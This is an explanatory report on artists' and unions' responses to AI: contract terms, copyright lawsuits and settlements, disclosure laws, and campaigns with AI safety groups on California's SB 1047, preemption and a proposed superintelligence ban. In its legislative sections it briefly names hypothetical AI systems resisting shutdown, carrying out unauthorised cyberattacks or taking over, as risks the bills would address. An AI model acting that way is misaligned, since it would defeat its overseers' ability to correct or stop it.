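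Artists also disagree about remedies. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that began among musicians' organisations in 2023, had 150 members in 33 countries by that summer. The campaign welcomes the new technology in its first principle, and one of its members is an AI music company. According to TheWrap's *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI*, it wants an opt-in system, in which companies may train only on work whose owners have agreed. It also wants a federal right of publicity, which would let people control the use of their voice and likeness. The big film studios refused to sign the campaign's principles, possibly because the fifth requires that human creators be paid.

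*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), a survey of artists, found that they did not wholly object to the use of their art in training, but did object to for-profit companies making money from it. Such an artist might let a university project train on their pictures but refuse Midjourney, even for payment. Other artists reject AI art entirely and attack the people who make or use it.

### What the unions won from the studios

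The WGA and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers' contract that followed established that AI is not a writer. If a studio generates a screenplay with ChatGPT and hires someone to improve it, the studio must treat that person as the first writer. Otherwise it could call the job a rewrite, which normally pays less than an original script.

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the other terms. A studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material. It cannot make writers use AI, but they may choose to with the studio's consent. The union won much less on training, where it only reserved the right to argue that studios may not use scripts to train AI.

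The actors won rules requiring consent and payment for digital replicas, including those of dead performers, according to SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Contract Gains*. A producer also needs an actor's consent to prompt an AI generator with the actor's name and features if the actor's eyes or nose, for example, are recognisable in the result.

Both unions agreed to new four-year contracts in 2026 without a strike. The writers approved theirs with 90.4% of 4,738 votes. The actors finished voting on 4 June, with 91.42% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The details of the actors' deal below come mainly from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

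| Subject | After the 2023 strikes | After the 2026 negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts that a studio licenses for AI training | The WGA may argue that training is forbidden | The studio must notify the WGA and discuss the licence if asked |
| Replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | The same protection as for replicas made from a scan |
| Replicas that the producer did not make | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least a day performer's rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a human would get them |
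| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replicas during a strike | No explicit ban | Banned wherever the actor could have refused the work |
| Wholly synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a promise to use them only for "significant additional value" |

The last row was the most contested. Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated "actress" who resembles no particular person, so a producer would need no one's consent to use her. SAG-AFTRA was expected to demand that a producer who used such a performer pay a human's wage into a fund, an idea nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider it.

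A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union, bargain, and show that the performer adds significant value, even compared with a replica of a real actor. If they can't agree, the union can ask an arbitrator to award damages. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, sees that uncertainty as a deterrent. He also expects the process to take about a month, which a production would have to schedule for. Producers with flexible schedules and good lawyers may be less deterred, but it will take a few cases to find out.

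The actors have the same right as the writers to be notified about AI training, but the wording leaves large gaps. It applies when a producer is paid to license performances to an outside company, and that company uses them for an AI system it sells to the public. A studio that trains its own model on its own films doesn't have to tell anyone. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) notes that the writers' contract contains no commitment to pay writers for training. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that licensing scripts would become "slightly more onerous" for the studios, which seems right. The WGA had put its effort into its failing health fund, which will get $321 million over the four years.

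Directors got a say over AI-generated footage and an employer-funded programme to help them learn the new tools, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. As WGA members voted, the union's own staff in Los Angeles were two months into a strike whose demands included protection from AI.

These contracts are the strongest protections on AI that any creative workers have won, because a union can enforce them. But they bind only film and television studios, and neither OpenAI nor Midjourney has signed one with any of these unions. Novelists and freelance illustrators have no such contract, so they, like most artists and writers, have to rely on the courts.

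### The lawsuits

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider, among other things, whether the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new instead of reproducing the original, and whether it harms the market for the original. AI companies argue that training passes this test because a model learns patterns from a work and doesn't republish it. Artists answer that the model competes with them for the same clients.

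The first class action against makers of image generators began in January 2023. In *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* (2023), the artists Karla Ortiz, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and later added Runway. Judge William Orrick dismissed several of their claims, but in August 2024 he allowed copyright claims against all four companies to go ahead. He also allowed a trademark claim over Midjourney's list of 4,700 names, which the artists say implied that they endorsed the product.

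More than two years later, nobody has ruled on whether the training was legal. A hearing on that question was due in November 2026, but in February Orrick moved it to February 2027 at the artists' request, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported. In September he moved it again, to 29 September 2027, also at their request and over Stability AI's opposition. At that hearing he will consider whether the three can represent artists in general, and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying he does not expect to allow more delays. There is no trial date. By the hearing, the case will be four years and eight months old, and the generators the artists complained about in 2023 will be long out of date.

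Writers have got further. In 2024 Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for training its chatbot, Claude, on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, millions of them, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But he ruled that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading more than 7 million books from pirate sites and keeping them in a permanent library.

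A jury was due to set the damages in December 2025. For each book, American law allows from $750 up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Anthropic settled first, for $1.5 billion, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train* (2026) puts the number of books covered at just over 482,000, which gives the following sums:

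| Step | Amount per book |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion divided by 482,000 books | $3,112 |
| After $101.6 million in lawyers' fees | $2,901 |
| The author's half, if a publisher takes the other half | $1,451 |
| First instalment of that half, at 70% | $1,015 |

Administrative costs reduce this a little further. For these 482,000 books, the legal minimum would have been about $362 million and the maximum about $72 billion, so the authors settled for roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* mentions potential damages in the hundreds of billions, which must include books that the settlement left out. The number of books in the settlement is only about 7% of the number of files in the pirate library. Some of the other files were duplicates, and many were books that nobody had registered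 with the US Copyright Office in time.

Some authors objected that the sum was too small. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, replied that they were not being realistic about the risks of a trial, and gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then rights holders had claimed about 91% of the books. The first payments were expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. About 350 authors had opted out, some of them hoping to win more on their own, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026).

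Both sides claimed victory. Bartz said that authors had been able to tell Anthropic "You can't steal our stuff!" Anthropic's lawyer stressed the ruling that training is fair use, "which remains the law today". That overstates the ruling's force, because one district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts and, according to Thubron's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, no higher court will now review it. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs and other works. In October 2026 a judge in a music publishers' case over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The WGA and SAG-AFTRA filed a brief that month supporting the *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

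Still, if other judges follow Alsup, the $1.5 billion settlement will be a much smaller win for writers than it looks, because the money was for piracy and a company that wants to train on a book could buy one copy. At an assumed $20 each, 7 million books would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. The author would earn an ordinary royalty on a single sale, or nothing if the copy was second-hand. That royalty is a form of compensation, but the author would get no credit and would hardly have consented.

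### Disclosure and likeness laws

To sue, an artist has to know what a company copied. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had this problem when it sued Stability AI in Britain and needed to show that some of the copying had taken place there. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* describes how Getty struggled to establish who had trained what and where, partly because Stability AI had kept few records. Getty dropped the claim during the trial. The High Court then rejected its other main copyright argument, ruling that the trained model does not store copies of the pictures, and Getty appealed. Even with a legal department, Getty could not prove where the training had happened, so an individual illustrator has little chance of doing so.

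California's Assembly Bill 412, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, attempts to deal with this. Developers would have to document the copyrighted works they train on, answer rights holders' questions about their own works within 30 days, and pay a penalty if they don't. The bill's sponsors, the Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors, SAG-AFTRA and the Authors Guild, hoped to bring 500 people to a hearing at Stanford in December 2025. An earlier California law already required developers to publish a summary of their training data from January 2026, but EIN Presswire's *Creators To Testify In First Mass Mobilization For AI Accountability* (2025), the campaigners' announcement, claimed that California would become the first state to require transparency about training data. AB 412 would add the requirement to answer individual artists.

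The bill had not passed when the campaigners went to Stanford, and the WGA's list of its political work, updated in November 2026, records its support for the bill but no result. Disclosure wouldn't by itself get anyone paid, but artists would learn whether they have a case, and companies would find it harder to negotiate a licence without saying what they have already taken.

The federal NO FAKES Act would let people take action against anyone who makes or distributes an unauthorised digital replica of their voice or likeness. The Human Artistry Campaign asked Congress for something close to this in 2023. The act too was still a bill at the end of 2025. It would help singers whose voices are cloned and politicians who appear in fake videos, which may be why it has supporters in both parties. It would not help Ortiz, because an imitation of her painting style copies neither her face nor her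 voice.

### Copyright as a brake on AI

Some people in AI safety have seen these disputes as a way to slow AI down. The essay *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* appeared when artists were complaining about DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator. It argues that models need enormous amounts of data, that companies take most of it without a licence, and that if a court made them license it, they would have less data and less capable models. Because lawsuits are expensive, it suggests that donors could pay for the artists' case, as the investor Peter Thiel had paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted the website Gawker.

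*Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a proposal on the donor website Manifund, set out a broader plan to fund lawsuits over AI's present harms. Its author, a member of the AI safety community, argued that courts can act on concrete harms but not on future ones, and that stopping present harms would also block some paths to extinction. He hoped that funding these cases would win over other "cash-strapped communities who have started to get cross with us". *Legal assistance for victims of AI* proposed a charity that would help people sue over harmful AI products, to make AI less attractive to investors.

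These proposals met several objections. One reply to *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* was that anyone who wants to ban such models should say so, and that banning them indirectly is "evil". Another was that a licensing rule would only move progress to other groups, not slow it. The essay *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* objects to the artists' cause itself. Its author sympathises with people who will lose their income, but thinks that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be worth far more. The author also expects most readers of LessWrong, a forum popular in AI safety, to agree, which gives artists good reason to doubt their new allies.

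The complaint about honesty has some force. A donor who funds an artist's lawsuit need not share her reasons, but she should know his, because they will want different things when the company makes an offer. The artist may be happy with a payment and a licensing deal, but the donor wanted the model never to exist.

It is unclear whether the plan would work, and events since then have been discouraging. *Andersen* has moved too slowly to matter to anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment was the largest known US copyright recovery, but it is less than 0.1% of the company's expected $2 trillion valuation. Under Alsup's ruling, companies have a cheap way to go on training that is legal, at least in his court. This could still change if a court in another case ruled that training itself is infringement, especially if it ordered a company to destroy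 its models.

Even then, licensing might slow the wrong companies. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues that a developer can't identify the owners of billions of works, let alone make a deal with each, and that only the richest firms could afford to try. It also argues that vulnerable artists are unlikely to see much of the money. Simple arithmetic supports this for images. If a company set aside $1 billion for 2 billion images, it would pay 50 cents an image, or $500 to an illustrator with a thousand pictures online. Novelists would do better, because there are far fewer books.

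If only a few of the biggest companies could afford to train large models, regulators might find the industry easier to supervise, which some people in AI safety would welcome. Many in AI ethics would see such an industry as the concentration of power they have been warning about.

### Where artists and AI safety campaigners part

The remedies that the two groups favour would have quite different effects:

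| Remedy | Pay for past use | Pay for future use | Effect on more powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for pirated copies | Yes | No | Very small so far |
| A duty to license training data | Not by itself | Yes | Slows companies that can't afford the licences |
| Disclosure of training data | No, but it helps artists sue | No, but it helps them bargain | Little |
| A halt to training more powerful models | No | No | Stops it for as long as the halt lasts |

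A halt to AI development would leave today's image generators running, and they are already good enough to take an illustrator's commissions. Licensing could fully compensate every artist without reducing the danger that worries Hinton or Yudkowsky. It might even increase that danger, since a company with licences for all its data has settled its main legal problem and can carry on with investors' support. Performers have supported safety campaigners' bills and statements, so the two groups can work together, but neither gets what it most wants from the remedy the other prefers.

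Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to take more care over safety, but Anthropic also had 7 million pirated books. These facts don't strictly contradict each other, since a company could control its models perfectly and still have stolen every book they learned from. Other AI companies, which make fewer claims about safety, face similar lawsuits. But authors who have just collected a settlement from Anthropic have a practical reason to prefer enforceable rules to a company's assurances that it will be careful. Most safety campaigners say they want enforceable rules for AI companies too.

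## What happened when these groups campaigned together?

In 2024, safety campaigners and performers campaigned together for an enforceable rule by supporting a bill in California. Since then, parts of the safety community have campaigned alongside artists, unions and a few people from AI ethics at least four more times.

### California's safety bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations, probably more than any developer had used by then. The developer of such a model would have had to:

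- write a safety plan before training, follow it and publish an edited copy
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely
- test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours
- leave employees free to report dangers to the authorities

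A critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid.

Three organisations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Economic Security Project Action campaigns against monopolies and for cash payments to poorer families. Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode, began in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure that would have let algorithms help decide who stays in jail before trial. So at least one sponsor came to AI policy through the kind of harm that AI ethics researchers study.

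SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of SB 1047. In September 2024 more than 125 actors, directors and writers, including Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and J. J. Abrams, also asked him to sign it. Self-interest doesn't explain this support well, because nothing in the bill dealt with digital replicas, scripts or training data, and SAG-AFTRA had separate bills for its own demands. Newsom signed two of those bills, both on replicas, twelve days before he decided on SB 1047. Data workers had even less to gain, since the bill protected contractors who reported dangers only if they worked on the risk of critical harm. No data workers' organisation is known to have taken part in the campaign.

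Few prominent people from AI ethics campaigned for the bill, and some researchers who shared their scepticism disliked its approach. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for debunking inflated claims about AI, had argued that March that safety is not a property of a model, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell worked, joined Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI in raising concerns about the bill's effect on developers who publish their models for anyone to use. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold was also a problem, because the face recognition program that led Detroit's police to Robert Williams almost certainly cost far less and would not have been covered.

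OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed it by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he complained that the bill would regulate the most expensive models even when they did harmless jobs, but not smaller models used for sensitive decisions.

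Many AI ethics researchers could have written that passage, but Newsom's later decisions make it hard to believe that present harms were his main concern. In October 2025 he vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Two weeks earlier he had signed Senate Bill 53, Wiener's smaller successor to SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it drops SB 1047's requirements for audits and the ability to shut a model down.

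### Keeping the states' right to legislate

California could try again only because no federal law prevented it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call this federal preemption.

The clause threatened state laws that mattered to nearly every group in the dispute. Colorado had a law against discrimination by AI systems, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act protected singers from voice cloning. New York's legislature was about to pass the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced models. Parents wanted to keep state laws that protected their children online.

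No single organisation ran or paid for the opposition. Demand Progress, a left-wing campaign group, got more than 100 organisations to sign a letter to Congress. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against the clause, Encode and other safety groups lobbied against it, and SAG-AFTRA opposed it on behalf of performers. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises at Google's parent company, signed the Demand Progress letter. The union had campaigned for better pay for the contractors who rate Google's search results, and was the closest to a data workers' organisation in any of the five campaigns.

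In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter, five-year ban with exemptions for laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Critics objected that the exemptions would not cover a law that placed an "undue" burden on AI, and a company could claim that almost any law did so. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and in the early hours of 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

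The margin overstates the alliance's strength, because even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Republican governors who wanted to keep their powers may well have influenced Republican senators more than any campaigner did. But artists' interests mattered at the decisive moment, because the senator who broke the deal represents Tennessee, home to Nashville's music industry.

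Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add preemption to a bill, this time the annual defence bill, but gave up in December. Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials found burdensome. He also asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws, with an exception for laws on children's safety but none for laws protecting performers' voices.

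An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states continued to regulate AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) urged states that had regulated AI to mobilise against the order, which it called "blatant industry capture". In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Illinois had passed a bill the institute considered the country's strongest on AI safety.

Both sides also spent on elections. According to Fortune (2026), groups concerned with AI had put more than $50 million into the year's races by late June. Nearly $28 million came from "pro-safety" groups and $22 million from groups that want fewer rules. The two sides had fought over the same race only once, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost his primary for a seat in Congress. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, one of the main "pro-safety" groups,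 so novelists who want strict AI laws may find that their side's election campaign is partly funded by a company that pirated their books.

Whether federal law would preempt state AI laws was still unsettled in the autumn of 2026. Congress was having trouble agreeing even on modest AI rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Meanwhile, AI law in the United States came mostly from the states.

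### The statement against superintelligence

People could oppose preemption without saying which AI laws they wanted. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, asked its allies to sign a more specific demand. The one-sentence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The institute could afford such campaigns mainly because Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given it a very large donation in 2021.

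The signatories were a far broader group than in 2023. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; a former president of Ireland; and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. None of the first signatories the institute named in its publicity came from AI ethics.

The signatories meant different things by "superintelligence". In a comment published with his signature, Gordon-Levitt complained that technology companies used the word to mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and keeps users hooked so that the companies can show them advertisements. Hinton means a machine that could take over. Banning that kind of machine would still leave the chatbots Gordon-Levitt complained about on the market.

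The statement did not specify which country should impose the ban or under what law, and no government adopted it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. Because they signed as individuals, the list doesn't show whether any data workers' organisation agreed, and data labellers could have signed without giving their occupation.

Two months later Gordon-Levitt helped to found the Creators Coalition on AI, with the director Daniel Kwan, the actor Natasha Lyonne and others. More than 500 people, most of them from film and television, backed it at the start. Hollywood's crafts bargain with the studios separately, and the coalition gives them a place to agree on common standards for AI. It wants consent and payment for the use of creative work, protection for jobs, safeguards against deepfakes, and a central role for people in making art, but it does not reject the technology. These are the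 artists' own demands and do not include a ban on superintelligence, so Gordon-Levitt pursued that ban through a separate organisation.

### The pro-human principles

The Future of Life Institute then tried to put many causes into one document. It invited religious groups, unions, conservatives and progressives to a meeting called "Keep the Future Human" in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. According to the institute's own announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the participants wrote the document's principles in several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. The institute wrote the preamble itself (Future of Life Institute, *Keep The Future Human*, 2026).

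The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out on 4 March. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles, but the published text has 33:

| Theme | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support; an off-switch for powerful systems |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
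| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of whether chatbots make users suicidal; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility of AI companies | 7 | Liability for defects; criminal penalties for some executives |

Artists appear in the preamble, which complains that AI companies want to replace humans as "creators", but the 33 principles offer them little. None mentions copyright, permission to train on someone's work, or payment for it. One principle would let people have their personal data removed from training sets. That would help an actor whose face is in a data set more than an illustrator whose pictures are, because a drawing of a dragon is not personal data about the person who drew it. The labels would help artists more, because clients who want human work could at least see which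 work was made by AI.

The principles don't mention data workers' pay, contracts, trauma or right to form a union. Under the principle against deceptive identity, an AI should identify itself as artificial. The secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association had the reverse problem, because he was a human typing replies that a company sold as AI. The principle that companies must describe their systems honestly might cover his case, though its drafters were probably thinking of exaggerated claims about software.

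The declaration does not mention discrimination either, although *Gender Shades* and the false arrests in Detroit had made it the best-documented harm in AI ethics. This is probably because conservatives and progressives can agree about children and monopolies more easily than about race. A person wrongly arrested because of face recognition would still benefit from some of the text, such as the principle that nobody may use AI to escape legal responsibility.

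### Who signed

By May 2026 the list of organisations had more than 250 entries. SAG-AFTRA signed, and more than a dozen individual signatories gave it as their affiliation. The Professional Audiobook Narrators Association, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, also signed. Each of SB 1047's three sponsors either signed or had a sister organisation or staff who did. So did Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies AI models that use licensed data.

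Meredith Whittaker's endorsement was the biggest surprise from the ethics side. In 2023 she had dismissed talk of conscious machines as ghost stories, and the declaration she later endorsed would ban superintelligence. Her endorsement does not necessarily mean she had changed her mind about conscious machines, because the declaration also contains much that she had wanted for years, including action against monopolies and against companies' influence over the rules that govern them. Signatories could record reservations, and the Project Liberty Institute wrote that some of the liability provisions needed more work.

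DAIR and the AI Now Institute were not on the list. Neither were the Writers Guild, the Authors Guild, the Concept Art Association or the Creators Coalition on AI, though Gordon-Levitt signed under the name of his own company. The list also had no data workers' organisations, such as the Data Labelers Association, the African Content Moderators Union, Turkopticon or the global alliance of moderators' unions.

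The list is long but untidy. One Brazilian professor appears four times, some organisations appear twice, and many of the organisations seem to be one-person companies. About 20 of the individual signatories are staff or founders of the Future of Life Institute. A 12-year-old boy signed because he was worried about "our depressing future as a species". If a well-known union is missing from the list, that is good evidence that it had not signed by May, but it doesn't show that the union had refused. Some people may have helped to write the text without signing it, and a data worker could have signed without mentioning the job.

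The institute ran an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states and paid for a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) presents the results as strong support. In the poll, 83% of respondents agreed with the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements and few people would choose to give up control. The figure is also lower than the 95% of both Democrats and Republicans who wanted AI regulated, according to what Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, had told the meeting in New Orleans (G20 Interfaith Forum, *Keep the Future Human*).

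The signatories included Humans First, a group that speaks mainly to the populist right. It lists Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's programme *War Room*, among its people. It is separate from the similarly named Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 to build a movement across party lines before the 2028 election. Humans in Control ultimately wants an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control, and it appealed for donors and volunteers on the main effective altruism forum. Both organisations want to turn worry about jobs, children and ordinary life into support for limits on advanced AI. Artists are welcome in such a movement, but neither organisation is an artists' group.

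### The assembly and the bill to ban superintelligence

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought many of these people together in Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. The timing was good, because Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic and, days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports nearly 300 people in the ballroom while Senator Bernie Sanders spoke. The Future of Life Institute claims more than 650 participants. Both figures could be right, because people come and go during an all-day event.

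*Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) shows how broad the alliance had become. The speakers it lists include Coxon, Bannon, Gordon-Levitt, the actor Ashley Judd, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and several union leaders. Blackburn also spoke, a year after she had helped to block preemption, as did Bores, soon after his defeat.

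Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, asked Congress to protect children. She warned that parents would not accept a "bad AI law" in exchange for a good law on children's safety online. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed to an agreement that teachers' unions had reached with Microsoft without waiting for Congress. It protects students' data from use in AI training and requires the company to tell teachers more about how its products work.

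Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of the technology companies, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump and President Xi Jinping to negotiate a pause. Bannon wanted to send Chinese researchers home from American laboratories and end all exchange of chips and knowledge with China. Curi (2026) concluded in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers mostly wanted stronger safeguards but did not agree on what these should be. Bannon also told the audience, "We're not doomers." The institute had included him in a movement against superintelligence without requiring him to share its reasons for fearing the technology.

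Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the earlier date for the introduction, but Sanders was still promising to introduce the bill when he spoke at the assembly. The sponsors' summary, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has these main provisions:

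- A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence.
- A pause in advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models.
- Supervision by the department of the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.
- Up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, and the forced dissolution of companies that do.
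- An American policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

The bill goes further than the statement of October 2025 and the declaration of March 2026. Both would allow superintelligence once scientists were confident it was safe and the public agreed, so a person could sign either and still oppose a permanent ban. Sanders was closer to Bannon on export controls than their speeches suggested.

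The sponsors' summary defines a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk describes a broader definition that also covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the broader definition, a regulator could plausibly argue that some models already on sale are illegal.

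Two employees of AI companies, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, publicly supported the bill. Scholz, speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. But the sponsors' summary contains nothing on copyright, replicas, discrimination or data work, the harms that some of the bill's left-wing critics had wanted attention for. Phillips reports that many on the left were already organising against new data centres because of the energy and water they use. On the day of the assembly, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect people from higher electricity prices caused by data centres, so Congress was moving faster on a local complaint than on anything in the declaration.

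Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" the day before the assembly. A week later he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed unaware the word had a specific meaning, since he also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". Republicans controlled Congress, so the bill's sponsors wanted it to be a priority if Democrats won both houses in November.

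Two days after the midterm elections, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on the Senate results, titled "The pro-human movement is winning". The institute was judging its own campaign's success, and voters had many other reasons to choose a senator. The bill had not become law by December. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

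### What the alliances achieved

| Campaign | Main organiser | Artists and performers | Data workers' organisations | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Three sponsoring groups, one from AI safety | SAG-AFTRA, more than 125 Hollywood figures | None known | Passed by the legislature, vetoed |
| Preemption | None | SAG-AFTRA | Alphabet Workers Union, which has campaigned for raters | Blocked in Congress in 2025, then pursued by executive order |
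| Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute | Individual actors and musicians | Can't be told from a list of individuals | Declaration |
| 33 principles | Future of Life Institute | SAG-AFTRA, audiobook narrators | None on the list of May 2026 | Declaration |
| Assembly and bill | Future of Life Institute; Sanders and Casar | Gordon-Levitt, Judd | None among the speakers named in the press | Bill introduced, not passed |

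The clearest success was the campaign against preemption, which required the least agreement among its members. Singers could join to keep Tennessee's law and safety campaigners to keep New York's, without knowing what was in the other group's law. It also helped that removing a clause from a large bill is easier than passing a new law.

The laws that passed were narrow. Actors got their replica laws in California, and safety groups got Senate Bill 53, each with a much smaller coalition than the one that gathered in Washington. Five campaigns are too few to prove that a broad alliance makes laws harder to enact, especially as one man's veto stopped SB 1047. But so far a broad alliance has been far more useful for getting attention than for getting a law signed.

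The institute has had some smaller practical results. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm by AI companions. In the autumn the institute filed a brief supporting the *New York Times* in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The Writers Guild and SAG-AFTRA are also supporting the newspaper. The institute is a safety organisation, and none of its 33 principles required it to support writers in a copyright case.

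Nothing comparable has happened for data workers. The declaration contained none of the Data Labelers Association's demands, so the association had much less reason to sign it than to campaign for those demands itself. It was willing to do that abroad, and took them to Geneva three months after the declaration came out. Distance doesn't explain why data workers were absent from the signatories, since people signed from a school in Norway and a university in Rwanda.

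## On what terms could a lasting coalition work?

Data workers' organisations would need a better offer than a place on a list of signatories. Researchers have proposed terms for cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics since at least 2018, but they mostly addressed other scholars and said little about unions or artists' associations.

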